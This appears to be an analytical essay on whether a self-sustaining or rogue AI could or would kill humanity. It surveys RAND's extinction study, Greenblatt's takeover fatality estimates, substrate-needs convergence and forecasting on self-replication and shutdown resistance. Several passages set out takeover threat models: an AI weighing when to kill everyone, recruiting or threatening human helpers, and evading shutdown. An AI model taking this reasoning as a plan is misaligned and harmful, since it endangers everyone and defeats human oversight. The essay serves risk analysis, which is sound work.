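If 100,000 mines, substations and factories each needed an hour of human help a day, the work would fill only 12,500 eight-hour jobs. But if every site needed someone available at all times, each would need just over four people working 40 hours a week, or more than 400,000 in total. The AI could reduce this number by flying workers from place to place, grouping its factories together, or letting some sites stand idle until someone arrived. The number of workers needed therefore depends heavily on how large an AI population has to be and how much delay it can tolerate.

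Nobody has measured how many people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and would like someone to go through the whole production process and work out which steps people still do. Lee would pay more attention to humanoid robots. If robots improved quickly but few were humanoid, he would take that as a sign that people still had an essential role.

The number matters because a rogue AI might recruit a few hundred helpers by paying, deceiving or threatening them. It couldn't easily do the same with 20 million people in dozens of countries without first gaining a lot of power.

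### Would dependence stop an AI from killing everyone?

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replies that the AI might lose too. It would depend on a power grid with many parts that can break and on chips that last about five to seven years. An AI with long-term goals would risk those goals if it killed the people who maintain this equipment before making sure that it could do their jobs.

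The AI could test in advance whether it can manage without people by running a power grid or making chips. AI Impacts thinks people would notice these tests much more easily than a hidden wish to harm them. But if Cotra is right about automation, the AI would not need to hide the tests, because companies would put it in charge of power stations and chip factories to save money and would welcome its success.

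Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* presents AI's dependence on people as somewhat reassuring. An AI could safely do without people only once it controlled mining, chip-making and robot manufacturing, and robotics is still rudimentary. The post therefore predicts that AI will need people for physical work for years, but not forever.

An AI might not have to control the whole chain on the day it acted, as long as it could rebuild the chain before its equipment failed. People would leave a lot of equipment behind. If a sixth of the world's 15 million H100 equivalents failed each year, about 390,000 would still be working after twenty years. If they all wore out at around six years, almost none would be left by then. The AI could slow the losses by keeping spare chips switched off, and could run the others on solar panels, which often last for more than 25 years. It would still need robots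 to move panels, replace cables and repair each other, because without them it couldn't fix anything that broke. Even a few dozen good robots might let it survive by salvage for a long time.

A careful AI would also consider the risk of waiting. Suppose it thinks it would have a 40 per cent chance of failing to rebuild if it killed everyone today, but no such risk once it was self-sufficient. If people had a 5 per cent chance each year of shutting it down, waiting would be safer as long as it expected to become self-sufficient within about ten years. If they had a 20 per cent chance each year, waiting would be safer only if it expected to become self-sufficient within a little over two years. An AI's dependence on people therefore protects them less when it can already kill everyone and thinks they are likely to shut it down soon.

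### When the restraint fails

This assumes that the AI understands what it depends on. A system that had read every textbook on power grids but had never repaired a grid might overestimate its ability to maintain one. That mistake would not save us, because the AI would discover which skill it lacked only after the people who had that skill were dead.

Some AI systems might not care whether they survived. AI Impacts accepts that an AI could commit a kind of murder-suicide, as people sometimes do, but argues that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to kill everyone. Such an AI would have less reason to gather resources or get rid of rivals, but it might still want something it could achieve in a week and not care what happened to everyone, including itself, afterwards.

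An AI could also help someone who wanted to kill large numbers of people. The AI's interest in survival would be irrelevant if it followed instructions, and the person might not care what happened to it. This kind of misuse requires neither a self-sufficient AI nor a rogue one, and Noahpinion describes it as a more urgent danger than an AI that builds its own robot army.

A competent AI that wants to last would still have good reason to become self-sufficient first. Planned Obsolescence suggests asking how a model that tried to take over would become self-sufficient, and looking for steps in that direction. A rogue population on rented servers would struggle to hide these steps if they included building mines and chip factories. It would more likely have to take over industries that companies had already automated.

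### Kept alive, but as workers

*You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI* is more hopeful, and argues that an AI would have good reason to keep people around and support their wellbeing. Machines often break, the supply chain would be expensive and risky to replace, and nobody can predict the distant future. People would be useful insurance because they face different threats than machines do. For example, a solar storm that disabled the AI's computers might leave people able to repair them. An opinion piece in Live Science suggests that a superintelligence would have little reason to get rid of people, since they are already working hard, and willingly, to build server farms and mine rare earths for AI.

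An AI that dep­ends on human workers has a reason to keep some people alive, but not everyone. If Cotra's guess that it would need tens of millions of workers is right, it could do without more than 99 per cent of humanity, though it would also have to keep enough other people to feed and care for the workers. It wouldn't have to treat them well, just as people depend on chickens but keep billions of them, often in miserable conditions.

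An AI could also take control while everyone was still alive and working. People would still have some leverage, because they could refuse to work. A strike by tens of millions of power workers, miners and engineers might stop the machines, if they could organise it while an AI controlled their communications and pay. A strike would be much harder for a few thousand workers, since the AI could bribe or threaten them one at a time and train replacements.

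## Could such an AI kill everyone, and would it?

An AI that no longer needed people might still be unable to kill all of them, or might have no reason to try. Researchers who study whether an AI could kill everyone usually assume that it is hostile, while those who study whether it would let people live usually assume that it has already taken over. An agent that earns just enough to rent its servers fits neither assumption, so applying their results to it requires care.

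### Why extinction is hard

About eight billion people live on Earth, some of them in deserts, on remote islands and near the poles. According to *Extinction of the human species*, to cause extinction a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all these places and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. It would also have to succeed despite people's attempts to understand and respond to the threat.

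In 2025, a RAND team studied whether AI could cause human extinction. Its leader, Michael Vermeer, who also wrote RAND's paper on last-resort measures against a rogue AI, describes the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to refute it by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, engineered disease or the climate. They didn't consider whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

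RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads in total. If an AI launched them all, the explosions would miss a great many people, the fallout wouldn't cover all the world's farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did. It would be the worst disaster in history, but some people would probably survive.

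Disease is harder to dismiss. A germ that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 8,000, it would have to kill 999,999 people in every million. Isolated communities would also cut themselves off once they heard what was happening, so an AI would have to reach them some other way. The RAND team couldn't tell whether disease was a likely route to extinction but couldn't rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

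Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move, even to the poles if necessary. However, the team concluded that a deliberate industrial effort to overheat the planet could in principle make it uninhabitable. They called this a true extinction threat that might falsify their hypothesis, although they found it unclear what AI would contribute. An AI would have to organise very large-scale manufacturing and hide it from international monitoring.

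Vermeer concludes that AI could conceivably kill everyone, but only with great difficulty and only on purpose. Survivors of a lesser catastrophe wouldn't necessarily be safe, since a small, scattered population would be more vulnerable to the next drought or epidemic. The study is more useful for identifying the obstacles to extinction than for estimating its probability, because it covers only three methods and a very capable AI might think of others.

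### Which of the requirements would it meet?

Vermeer's team thought an AI would fail to kill everyone if it lacked any one of four things. A self-sustaining AI on rented servers has only part of one of the four.

| An AI would need | Would a self-sustaining AI have it? |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | No. Paying for servers requires no such aim |
| Control of the physical systems involved | No, apart from machines it can reach through the internet |
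| The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing | In part. It has to find customers or victims and avoid removal |
| The ability to carry on without human maintainers | No. Only a self-sufficient AI has this |

The larger an AI agent's project, the more people it would have to deceive. It may need to tell only one lie to rent a server from a company that has little reason to check, but to hide a huge industrial project it would have to deceive suppliers, inspectors and several governments for years, and any of them could expose it.

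An AI could gain control of physical systems more suddenly. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. If those robots were already running mines and power stations, an AI that took them over might gain physical control and independence from human maintainers at the same time, so the four requirements should not be treated as independent.

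### Does it need to kill everyone at once?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, published a sharp reply to RAND's study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. On this view, once an AI had taken control of humanity in a similar way, it could cause extinction by any method and over any period.

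This is a good objection to treating the difficulty of a sudden massacre as the main obstacle. Isolated islanders might escape a germ, but an AI that ruled the world could still visit every island over the following century. The Dutch also had allies who could liberate them five years later, while nobody would be left to liberate humanity from an AI that controlled everything.

But the reply moves the difficulty to an earlier step. Vermeer's fourth requirement still applies as long as the AI relies on people's work. The Observatory also has to explain how the AI would gain control. The surrender of one small country to a large army next door is a poor guide, because a population of agents on rented servers has no army and people in 200 countries would have to surrender.

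### Who would intend the deaths?

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies possible disasters that kill all or almost all humans, which it calls omnicides, by who, if anyone, intends to kill. The killing can be unintentional, or intended by a state, an institution, an individual or an AI, and each scenario goes in the first of these five groups that fits. If someone intends to kill only some people but almost everyone dies as a result, the disaster still counts as intentional.

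They illustrate each group with a story. Two states programme drones to respond automatically whenever an enemy crosses certain lines, and each response crosses another line until the fighting spreads around the world. A self-sufficient robotics company ends up at war with governments and releases a biological weapon in desperation. A few people who want humanity to end use AI to plan an attack.

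In the story about an AI's own intentions, a system that runs a social media service realises that people might switch it off. It bribes and frightens an employee of another company into stealing a more general AI for it, and the two systems take over. They treat the surviving humans pleasantly until they have secretly built an economy that runs without human help, then use all living things, including people, as fuel and building material.

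This story comes closest to what people usually fear from a rogue AI. But a self-sustaining AI with no hostile aims of its own could also make murderous individuals more dangerous. A conspiracy normally weakens when its members change their minds or the police arrest them. An AI that pays its own bills could keep following their instructions afterwards.

In Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional case, robots gain legal rights, take over most jobs and become the main customers of a growing economy. Farmland earns more under solar panels than under crops, so people have less and less to eat and no money or votes to object. If a field could produce $1,000 worth of food or $10,000 worth of electricity, the robots could outbid every hungry family for it without intending any harm.

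Vermeer says that none of his scenarios could happen by accident. This is compatible with Critch and Tsimerman's account, because he considers attacks on people who still run their own affairs, whereas they describe people who have already lost their power. Their ending also falls short of the extinction he studied. If 99.9 per cent of people starved, eight million would be left, some of them in places not worth using for solar panels. The dates in these stories also seem much too early, because humanoid robots are still rare but become commonplace from 2027 in the stories.

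### What would happen after a takeover?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI systems took over against their developers' wishes, about half of all living people would die on average, and the chance of human extinction within 300 years would be 25 per cent. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. He defines takeover as AIs seizing practically all power, which an AI population in hiding would be far from doing.

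He considers three causes of death. The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial growth doesn't cause extinction.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| A wish to kill people, or to alter them so much that it amounts to death | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| Taking power and keeping it | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

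The chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. That gives the overall average:

25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%

Greenblatt estimates that industrial growth is the most likely cause of extinction. An AI that wanted as much energy and material as possible might boil the oceans or take the planet apart, and people would die unless it made an effort to protect them. But Greenblatt thinks the AI could put everyone in shelters, which would probably delay its expansion by less than a month. An AI planning for the next ten billion years, or about 120 billion months, would lose almost nothing by this delay.

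He puts the chance that an AI would care at least slightly about keeping people alive at about 85 per cent. It might have picked up some concern for people in training. Or others might reward it for sparing them, for instance aliens it met later who disliked the killing of weaker species. He also includes "acausal" trade, in which parties who can never communicate predict each other's choices and act as if they had made a deal. He thinks slight concern would fail to save people about 15 per cent of the time, once he allows for the possibility that the AI cares a lot:

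85% × 85% ≈ 72%

He raises this a little because the AI might not want rapid growth, which leaves roughly the 25 per cent in the table. The result depends heavily on the first guess, an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have slight concern for people. One reader of the notes put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, partly because he thinks training would have to go very well to produce real concern for people, in which case there would probably be no takeover. At 15 per cent, people would survive industrial growth only about 13 per cent of the time.

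### Would it spare a little sunlight?

Yudkowsky rejects the argument that a superintelligence would spare us because doing so would take so little of its energy. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar panels could leave a gap for us and lose almost nothing. His 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* points out that $77 is the same share of a $170 billion fortune, and that a man with that fortune won't send you $77 just because he can afford to. An AI that wanted all the energy it could get would also want the sunlight that reaches Earth.

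Paul Christiano takes a position close to Greenblatt's. In reply to Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. He puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50 per cent, rather than 99. Soares had raised a different worry by asking, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" People who might build a rival AI could deprive the first one of far more than the sunlight they use.

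The disagreement is partly about what it means to care slightly. Someone who likes tea a little but coffee much more may drink only coffee, rather than one cup of tea for every hundred cups of coffee. Likewise, an AI could think it slightly better for humans to exist and still always find a better use for their planet. Greenblatt instead means a willingness to set aside a billionth of what one has for someone else's sake. People often have this, but it's uncertain how many AI systems would, and how little this would take can't settle the question alone.

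Greenblatt also mentions cases in which slight concern wouldn't be enough, and two of them fit a population of self-sustaining agents rather well. In one, the AI is impatient. If it valued each year 10 per cent less than the year before, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it hoped for by almost 1 per cent. An agent that must pay its hosting company every week has good reason to value money now over money in a million years, although it might become more patient once it was secure.

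The other is competition. If several AIs are expanding and can't agree to wait, the one that stops to build shelters falls behind. A month's pause cuts its size relative to its rivals by about 6 per cent if industry doubles every year, and by half if industry doubles every month. A single secure ruler could be kind without being overtaken, but the agents that won a long struggle for machines might be the ones that never paused.

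The number of rogue AIs also matters during the takeover itself. Greenblatt thinks that having many different ones makes it more likely that one of them would benefit from mass death. If 50 independent groups each had a 2 per cent chance of deciding to cause it, the chance that at least one would decide to is about 64 per cent. Greenblatt also thinks weaker AIs would be likely to kill more people, because they would otherwise find it harder to win. Failed attempts could kill many people too. But an AI might want to keep its human allies during a long struggle, and killing at random would unite people against it.

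Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, doubts that many people would die as bystanders to an industrial boom. He expects them to fight back, unless they lost all their power almost instantly. So he thinks a takeover would probably cause either relatively few deaths or extinction. An average death toll doesn't show how likely extinction is. If a takeover had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise killed nobody, the average toll would be half of humanity, about the same as in Greenblatt's estimate, but extinction would be twice as likely as he estimates.

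### Trade and legal rights

People might not have to rely on an AI's kindness if it could gain more by trading with them than by attacking them. Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). Today, an AI can't own anything or enforce a contract, and its developer may switch it off at any time. If its goals differ from ours, it may therefore see attacking first as its safest choice, and people who understand this have a reason to attack it first. Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs the right to own property, make contracts and go to court.

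A simple game shows why this might help. The table gives one side's score, and the other side faces the same choices.

| | The other side keeps the peace | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace without trade | 3 | 0 |
| Keep the peace with trade | 5 | 0 |
| Attack | 4 | 1 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other side keeps the peace and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. With trade, each side does better by keeping the peace as long as the other does too. Attacking is still better if the other side is about to attack, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. For peace to hold, each side has to believe that the other will keep its promises.

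The proposal suits self-sustaining agents better than most kinds of AI, because they already support themselves by selling things. An agent with a legal bank account would have something to lose and less reason to hide. A court could fine it, and the authorities could require it to register its copies. But the same rights would protect its savings while it grew, and might let it buy the power stations and factories it would need to survive without people.

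Yudkowsky replies that trade protects people only while they have something to sell that the AI can't get more cheaply elsewhere. Two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything, but the weaker one may not earn enough to live on. If a worker, together with his food, housing and land, costs more than a robot that does the same job, a selfish employer will prefer the robot. Trade therefore gives an AI a good reason for peace while it depends on people, but a much weaker one afterwards, unless it values its reputation with other AIs or has become used to keeping its word.

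### Would machines change the planet until we died?

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen think that kindness and trade would both eventually fail. Their theory, substrate-needs convergence, is that any machine population able to maintain itself without people would gradually make the Earth uninhabitable for living things, even if it was designed to protect them. *Substrate Needs Convergence* limits the theory to fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems that last for a long time, so it doesn't apply to an agent that rents a server.

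Unlike instrumental convergence, as *The convergent dynamic we missed* explains, this process doesn't depend on an AI's own planning. The argument has five premises:

1. Machine parts wear out, so a self-sufficient system must keep making new ones.
2. The parts and the programs that run them change over time, and affect their surroundings in many ways.
3. Some of these effects help more machines of the same kind to exist, so they become more common.
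4. Machines need different conditions from living things.
5. No system can control itself well enough to stop this process.

A network of automated factories might copy whichever of its factories break down least. If damp air corrodes some of their parts, factories that happen to dry out the land around them will run more reliably, so the network will copy them. After many rounds of copying, the network could dry out half a continent, although no program in it ever had that goal.

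The first two premises are hard to deny, and the third is plausible in a case like this, where designs differ and the network copies the successful ones. It is less plausible for individual parts. A chip doesn't make other chips, and a factory can keep producing the same design from the same file for decades. A part's effect on its surroundings matters only if it leads to more orders for that part.

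The fourth premise confuses what machines can tolerate with what they need. Chips can work in conditions that would kill a person, but they also work well in an office. Making them requires extreme heat and dangerous chemicals, but a factory can contain both. The proponents are right that a machine economy wouldn't need breathable air or clean rivers. This removes one reason to protect them without creating a reason to destroy them.

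A stronger argument for conflict is based on heat rather than chemistry. People use roughly 20 terawatts of energy, nearly all of which ends up as heat. If a machine economy started at that level and grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would use about 1,000 times as much after three centuries. Spread over the Earth's surface, this would be about 39 watts per square metre, some ten times the extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Unlimited growth on Earth would therefore kill most living things within a few hundred years. But a system could avoid this by stopping its growth or putting its new factories in space.

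### Is control impossible?

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* summarises the theory, and its readers and defenders agree that the fifth premise is the crux. The premise is that, to keep its original goals against evolutionary pressure, an AI would need "strictly greater" control than any system could have. This is a claim of impossibility, so it needs a proof or something close to one.

The argument for this claim starts from the fact that no model of the world is complete. Sensors miss things, and a more intelligent system has more parts, which can interact in more unforeseen ways. Defenders of the claim cite a Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight in 2024 despite rules and inspections intended to prevent such failures. They add that a system for correcting errors removes only those it can detect, so the rest survive and spread.

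Critics reply that small errors don't have to build up. Engineers run complicated systems with very few failures by using backups and not pushing machines to their limits. If 100 new faults arise and inspectors fix a fifth of all existing faults each year, the number levels off at about 500. After the Boeing accident, the authorities grounded similar aircraft and airlines checked the bolts, so the accident doesn't show faults accumulating without limit.

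The undetectable errors are a more serious problem, but an error that kills people can't remain undetectable for long. A controller can monitor the health of people, crops and fish, and look for the cause when it declines, without tracing every effect of every machine. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators, damaged the ozone layer for decades before scientists discovered the problem in the 1970s, but governments agreed to phase them out in 1987. A harm that was irreversible by the time anyone noticed could still be fatal, which is a reason to be careful but doesn't prove that control must fail.

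One critic compares an AI that cares about people to a villager who learns that a werewolf's bite will soon turn him into a monster. If he loves his neighbours, he will kill himself before the full moon. Similarly, an AI as clever as its designers could work out that it would become dangerous and shut itself down. A defender answers that the AI might have lost its concern for people by then, or might have other goals it would rather live for. This is possible, but the reply assumes that concern for people fades quickly, which is a large part of what the theory is supposed to show.

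A weaker version of the theory is easier to accept. Redwood Research argues, in a post on alignment drift written with Alek Westover and Anshul Khandelwal, that AI systems are more likely to become misaligned the more often someone modifies them. A fixed set of tests would eventually miss misalignment caused by repeated changes. A machine economy that redesigned itself for centuries would therefore need new tests as well as old ones to stay safe. It is an open question whether new tests would be enough, but the argument doesn't show that they can't be.

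Substrate-needs convergence is therefore weakest in its new claim, that even a well-meaning machine civilisation must kill us. The theory isn't needed to show that a self-sufficient machine population indifferent to people could do so. Such a population would have no reason to limit its heat or pollution for our sake, and its ordinary growth could be enough to kill us.

Landry estimates that the process would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. *The convergent dynamic we missed* gives several reasons to expect it to be fast by the standards of evolution. Machines could reuse existing software, copy it exactly and replace their hardware within months, and they would start far from the conditions that suit them best. These reasons support an estimate of centuries instead of millions of years, but not the specific figure of 500. Even a few centuries would give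 people a long time to notice changes in the air or the rivers and respond, if they still had the power to do so.

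## How much should its arrival change p(doom)?

A self-sustaining AI could trigger a catastrophe, be a sign of danger, or both. So how much its arrival should raise your p(doom) is a different question from how much safer preventing it would have made us.

### Evidence without cause

Suppose you put p(doom) at 10 per cent, and you think self-sustaining AI has an 80 per cent chance of appearing if we are heading for doom and a 40 per cent chance if we aren't. Of 1,000 possible futures that fit these invented figures, 100 end in doom, and self-sustaining AI appears in 80 of those. It also appears in 360 of the 900 that don't end in doom. If it appears, we are in one of these 440 futures, 80 of which end in doom, so your p(doom) should rise to about 18 per cent.

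The same calculation is quicker with odds:

new odds of doom = old odds × (chance of arrival if doomed / chance of arrival if not)

The old odds are 1 to 9. Doubling them gives 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. The calculation holds even if the AI doesn't cause the doom. Rapid progress and careless companies could make both a self-sustaining AI and doom more likely, just as smoking causes both stained fingers and lung cancer. If that were the only link between them, preventing the AI wouldn't reduce the risk.

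How much p(doom) should change depends on how surprising the news is. If you thought self-sustaining AI was 95 per cent likely even in futures that go well, its arrival could raise a p(doom) of 10 per cent to at most about 10.5 per cent. Someone who has long expected AI agents to get loose should hardly change their estimate when one does, unless it happens much earlier than they expected.

If self-sustaining AI never appears, that is also evidence, and with the original figures it would lower p(doom) to under 4 per cent. But if you had given it only a 20 per cent chance of appearing in doomed futures and a 10 per cent chance in the others, its absence would lower p(doom) only to 9 per cent, because you hadn't expected it to appear in either case.

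### What would preventing it achieve?

To find out how much danger the AI itself adds, we have to estimate what it would go on to cause. Suppose that a self-sustaining AI has a 50 per cent chance of escaping containment, that an AI which escapes has a 10 per cent chance of taking over, and that a takeover has a 40 per cent chance of killing everyone. These figures are invented too:

50% × 10% × 40% = 2%

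Halving any of the three figures halves the result, but the takeover figure has the most room to rise. The result would be 4 per cent if escape were certain, 5 per cent if a takeover were sure to kill everyone, and 20 per cent if every escape led to a takeover. Segerie and Ngo mostly argued about the step from escape to takeover, so their disagreement matters more to the answer than one about how well hosting companies delete copies.

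The result also depends on what counts as doom. If a permanent takeover counts even when people survive it, the last link in the chain no longer applies and the result is 5 per cent.

Preventing a self-sustaining AI might reduce the risk by less than these figures suggest, because some of the same disasters would happen anyway. If AI systems run by companies would have killed everyone in half of these cases, prevention would reduce the risk by only one percentage point. So if the news raised your p(doom) from 10 to 18 per cent, and you think one point of that depends on this AI continuing to run, learning that the authorities had deleted every copy should lower your estimate only to 17 per cent.

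### What is wrong with multiplying guesses?

People often estimate each link separately and forget that the same hidden fact may affect all of them. In this example, the AI has a 20 per cent chance of being strong and an 80 per cent chance of being weak.

| | If strong | If weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes containment | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| Takes over if it escapes | 40% | 2.5% | 10% |
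| Kills everyone if it takes over | 60% | 35% | 40% |
| Does all three | 21.6% | 0.35% | 4.6% |

The averages are the same as before, but the real chance of extinction is 4.6 per cent instead of 2. Strong AIs are more likely to escape, so they make up 36 per cent of the AIs that do. The chance of a takeover after an escape is therefore 16 per cent, not the 10 per cent someone would estimate by considering a typical AI.

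A chain also leaves out other routes to extinction. Rogue agents that never take over might still start a war between two governments, or make it harder for countries to agree on a pause in AI development. Some omitted effects would reduce the risk. If a clumsy outbreak frightened governments into measures that cut the rest of the risk from 10 to 9 per cent, that 1-point drop would cancel half of the 2 points in the original chain.

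Finally, the 2 per cent estimate is much less exact than it looks. If the chance of escape could be from 25 to 75 per cent, of takeover from 2 to 30 per cent, and of extinction from 20 to 70 per cent, the result could be from 0.1 to nearly 16 per cent. The extremes are unlikely, but less so if one mistake about the AI's ability would push all three guesses the same way. The calculation is more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling on a number.

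### What sceptics and worriers expected

The best evidence of how well-informed people would react to replicating AI comes from an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and asked them to work out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

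Nine of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records at predicting events, and the other two were specialists. The 11 people in the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended or approved many of them. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and held video calls with someone from the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

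They were forecasting an existential catastrophe by 2100, which meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. This is narrower than many people's idea of doom, because it excludes AI systems taking permanent control but leaving billions of people alive in a rich economy. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, found the focus on extinction misleading for this reason. He roughly shared the concerned group's views but thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

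Over the course of the debate, the median forecast fell from 25 to 20 per cent in the concerned group and rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave the political response to AI as the reason. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone doesn't explain their disagreement.

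The participants also looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and that would change their minds about 2100. The one that best narrowed the gap was about the main abilities of a self-sustaining AI. The answer is yes if, by 31 December 2030, METR or a similar project concludes that state-of-the-art models can do all of the following:

- make detailed, workable plans for copying themselves without direct human help
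- gather the resources they need to run and to copy themselves
- resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment

The models must show these abilities in the real world or in tests that closely resemble it, and the evaluators decide what counts as effective.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 1% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 if yes | 1% | 25% |
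| Existential catastrophe by 2100 if no | 0.1% | 22.8% |

Each figure is the median of a group's answers, so a column doesn't describe any one person. In an appendix to the study, a yes typically moves a sceptic's estimate from 0.1 to 0.25 per cent, and a concerned participant's from 22.9 to 30.5 per cent. So a yes would multiply a typical sceptic's estimate by between 2.5 and 10, and raise a typical concerned participant's by a third at most.

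A sceptic with the figures in the table would raise her p(doom) tenfold, from about 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, if somebody found these abilities by 2030. But she gives that only a 1 per cent chance, so those futures contribute 1 per cent of 1 per cent, or 0.01 per cent, which is about a tenth of her total. Most of the risk she sees comes from futures in which nobody finds these abilities by 2030.

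### Why a "no" would bring them closer

A yes would usually push the groups further apart, rather than bring them together by alarming the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

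Blake puts the chance of a yes at 15 per cent and Yael puts it at 31.5 per cent. Both think a no is more likely, so they expect the gap between them to be about one percentage point, or 5 per cent, smaller in 2030. This makes the question one of the best the participants found. It was the best for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worrier, while the runner-up was the best for only seven.

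The effect is small because Blake and Yael disagree mainly about what would happen after AI became able to copy itself and survive, rather than about whether it will soon be able to. The sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and they generally expected society to respond well to danger. They also expected AI to take much longer to become the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

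### Would a "yes" be good news?

Several people in the concerned group said that a yes would make them less worried, and two would lower their forecasts a lot. One of the two, called Ume in the study, would go from 60 to 3 per cent. Ume thought it would be reckless to let a misaligned model demonstrate these abilities in an open environment, so if a test took place and we survived it, the model was probably aligned. Others thought a yes would show that evaluators were doing their jobs, or would lead governments to act.

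Some sceptics would raise their estimates a lot. Kim would go from 0.02 to 5 per cent, because a single mistake or malicious person might then be enough to release an "AGI virus" that hid from everyone. Gus would go from 0.5 to 5 per cent, partly because the AI's arrival would show that people were building networks that were difficult to control. Unlike Kim, Gus mostly treated the AI's abilities as evidence of danger rather than a cause of it.

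The study can't separate these two kinds of reasoning. Participants gave the forecast they would make if they knew the answer was yes, and Rosenberg and colleagues think most of them took into account everything else that a yes would suggest about the world. So the rise in Yael's forecast from 22.9 to 30.5 per cent doesn't mean that preventing replication would reduce the risk by nearly eight percentage points.

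The question is also about a test result, not a self-sustaining AI getting loose. Ume's reassurance depends on the model cooperating with a test, and would disappear if a system were already copying itself without being asked to. But an agent that supported itself with an old open-weight model and a few scams would also be a self-sustaining AI, and it wouldn't show that the best models could resist a serious attempt to shut them down. Before updating on the news, you would need to know which model the agent was using, who had launched it and how hard anyone had tried to stop it.

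### Do the results of 2026 count as a "yes"?

By October 2026, AI systems had met parts of the criterion but apparently not all of it. Palisade's chain of copies is good evidence that AI systems can replicate, although the model that copied itself was small, open-weight and not state of the art. Agents have obtained computing power by breaking into machines, but there is little evidence that they can maintain a supply for long.

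The hardest requirement is resisting shutdown. A lenient evaluator might accept an agent that rented servers from several companies and replaced any copy it lost. A strict one would require copies to survive while hosting companies and investigators hunted for them, which no experiment has tested. Zoe, one of the concerned participants, expected this to be difficult because cloud computers keep logs that people can use to trace copies. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't show that agents can do this, because nobody has shown that the agents involved could have kept running after their test ended.

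A generous evaluator might still say yes on weak evidence before the end of 2030, as some sceptics expected. Blake and another sceptic suspected that safety organisations would have an incentive to find dangerous abilities, and James, also a sceptic, pointed out that a model might only barely have all three.

The results so far should make a yes seem more likely, and we can work out what that implies. If Yael now gave it a 60 per cent chance instead of 31.5, and changed nothing else, her forecast would be:

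(60% × 30.5%) + (40% × 19.4%) ≈ 26%

That is about three points higher than in 2023. The same change would raise Blake's estimate from 0.20 to 0.21 per cent. Both might also have changed their minds about other things since then, such as how well governments and companies respond.

### What do the public figures mean?

In September 2026, p(doom) became a subject of popular debate when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios, which reported that the post had over 110 million views, listed p(doom) estimates from several well-known people. The table adds the median estimates from a larger tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022.

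| Who | Probability | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom" | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
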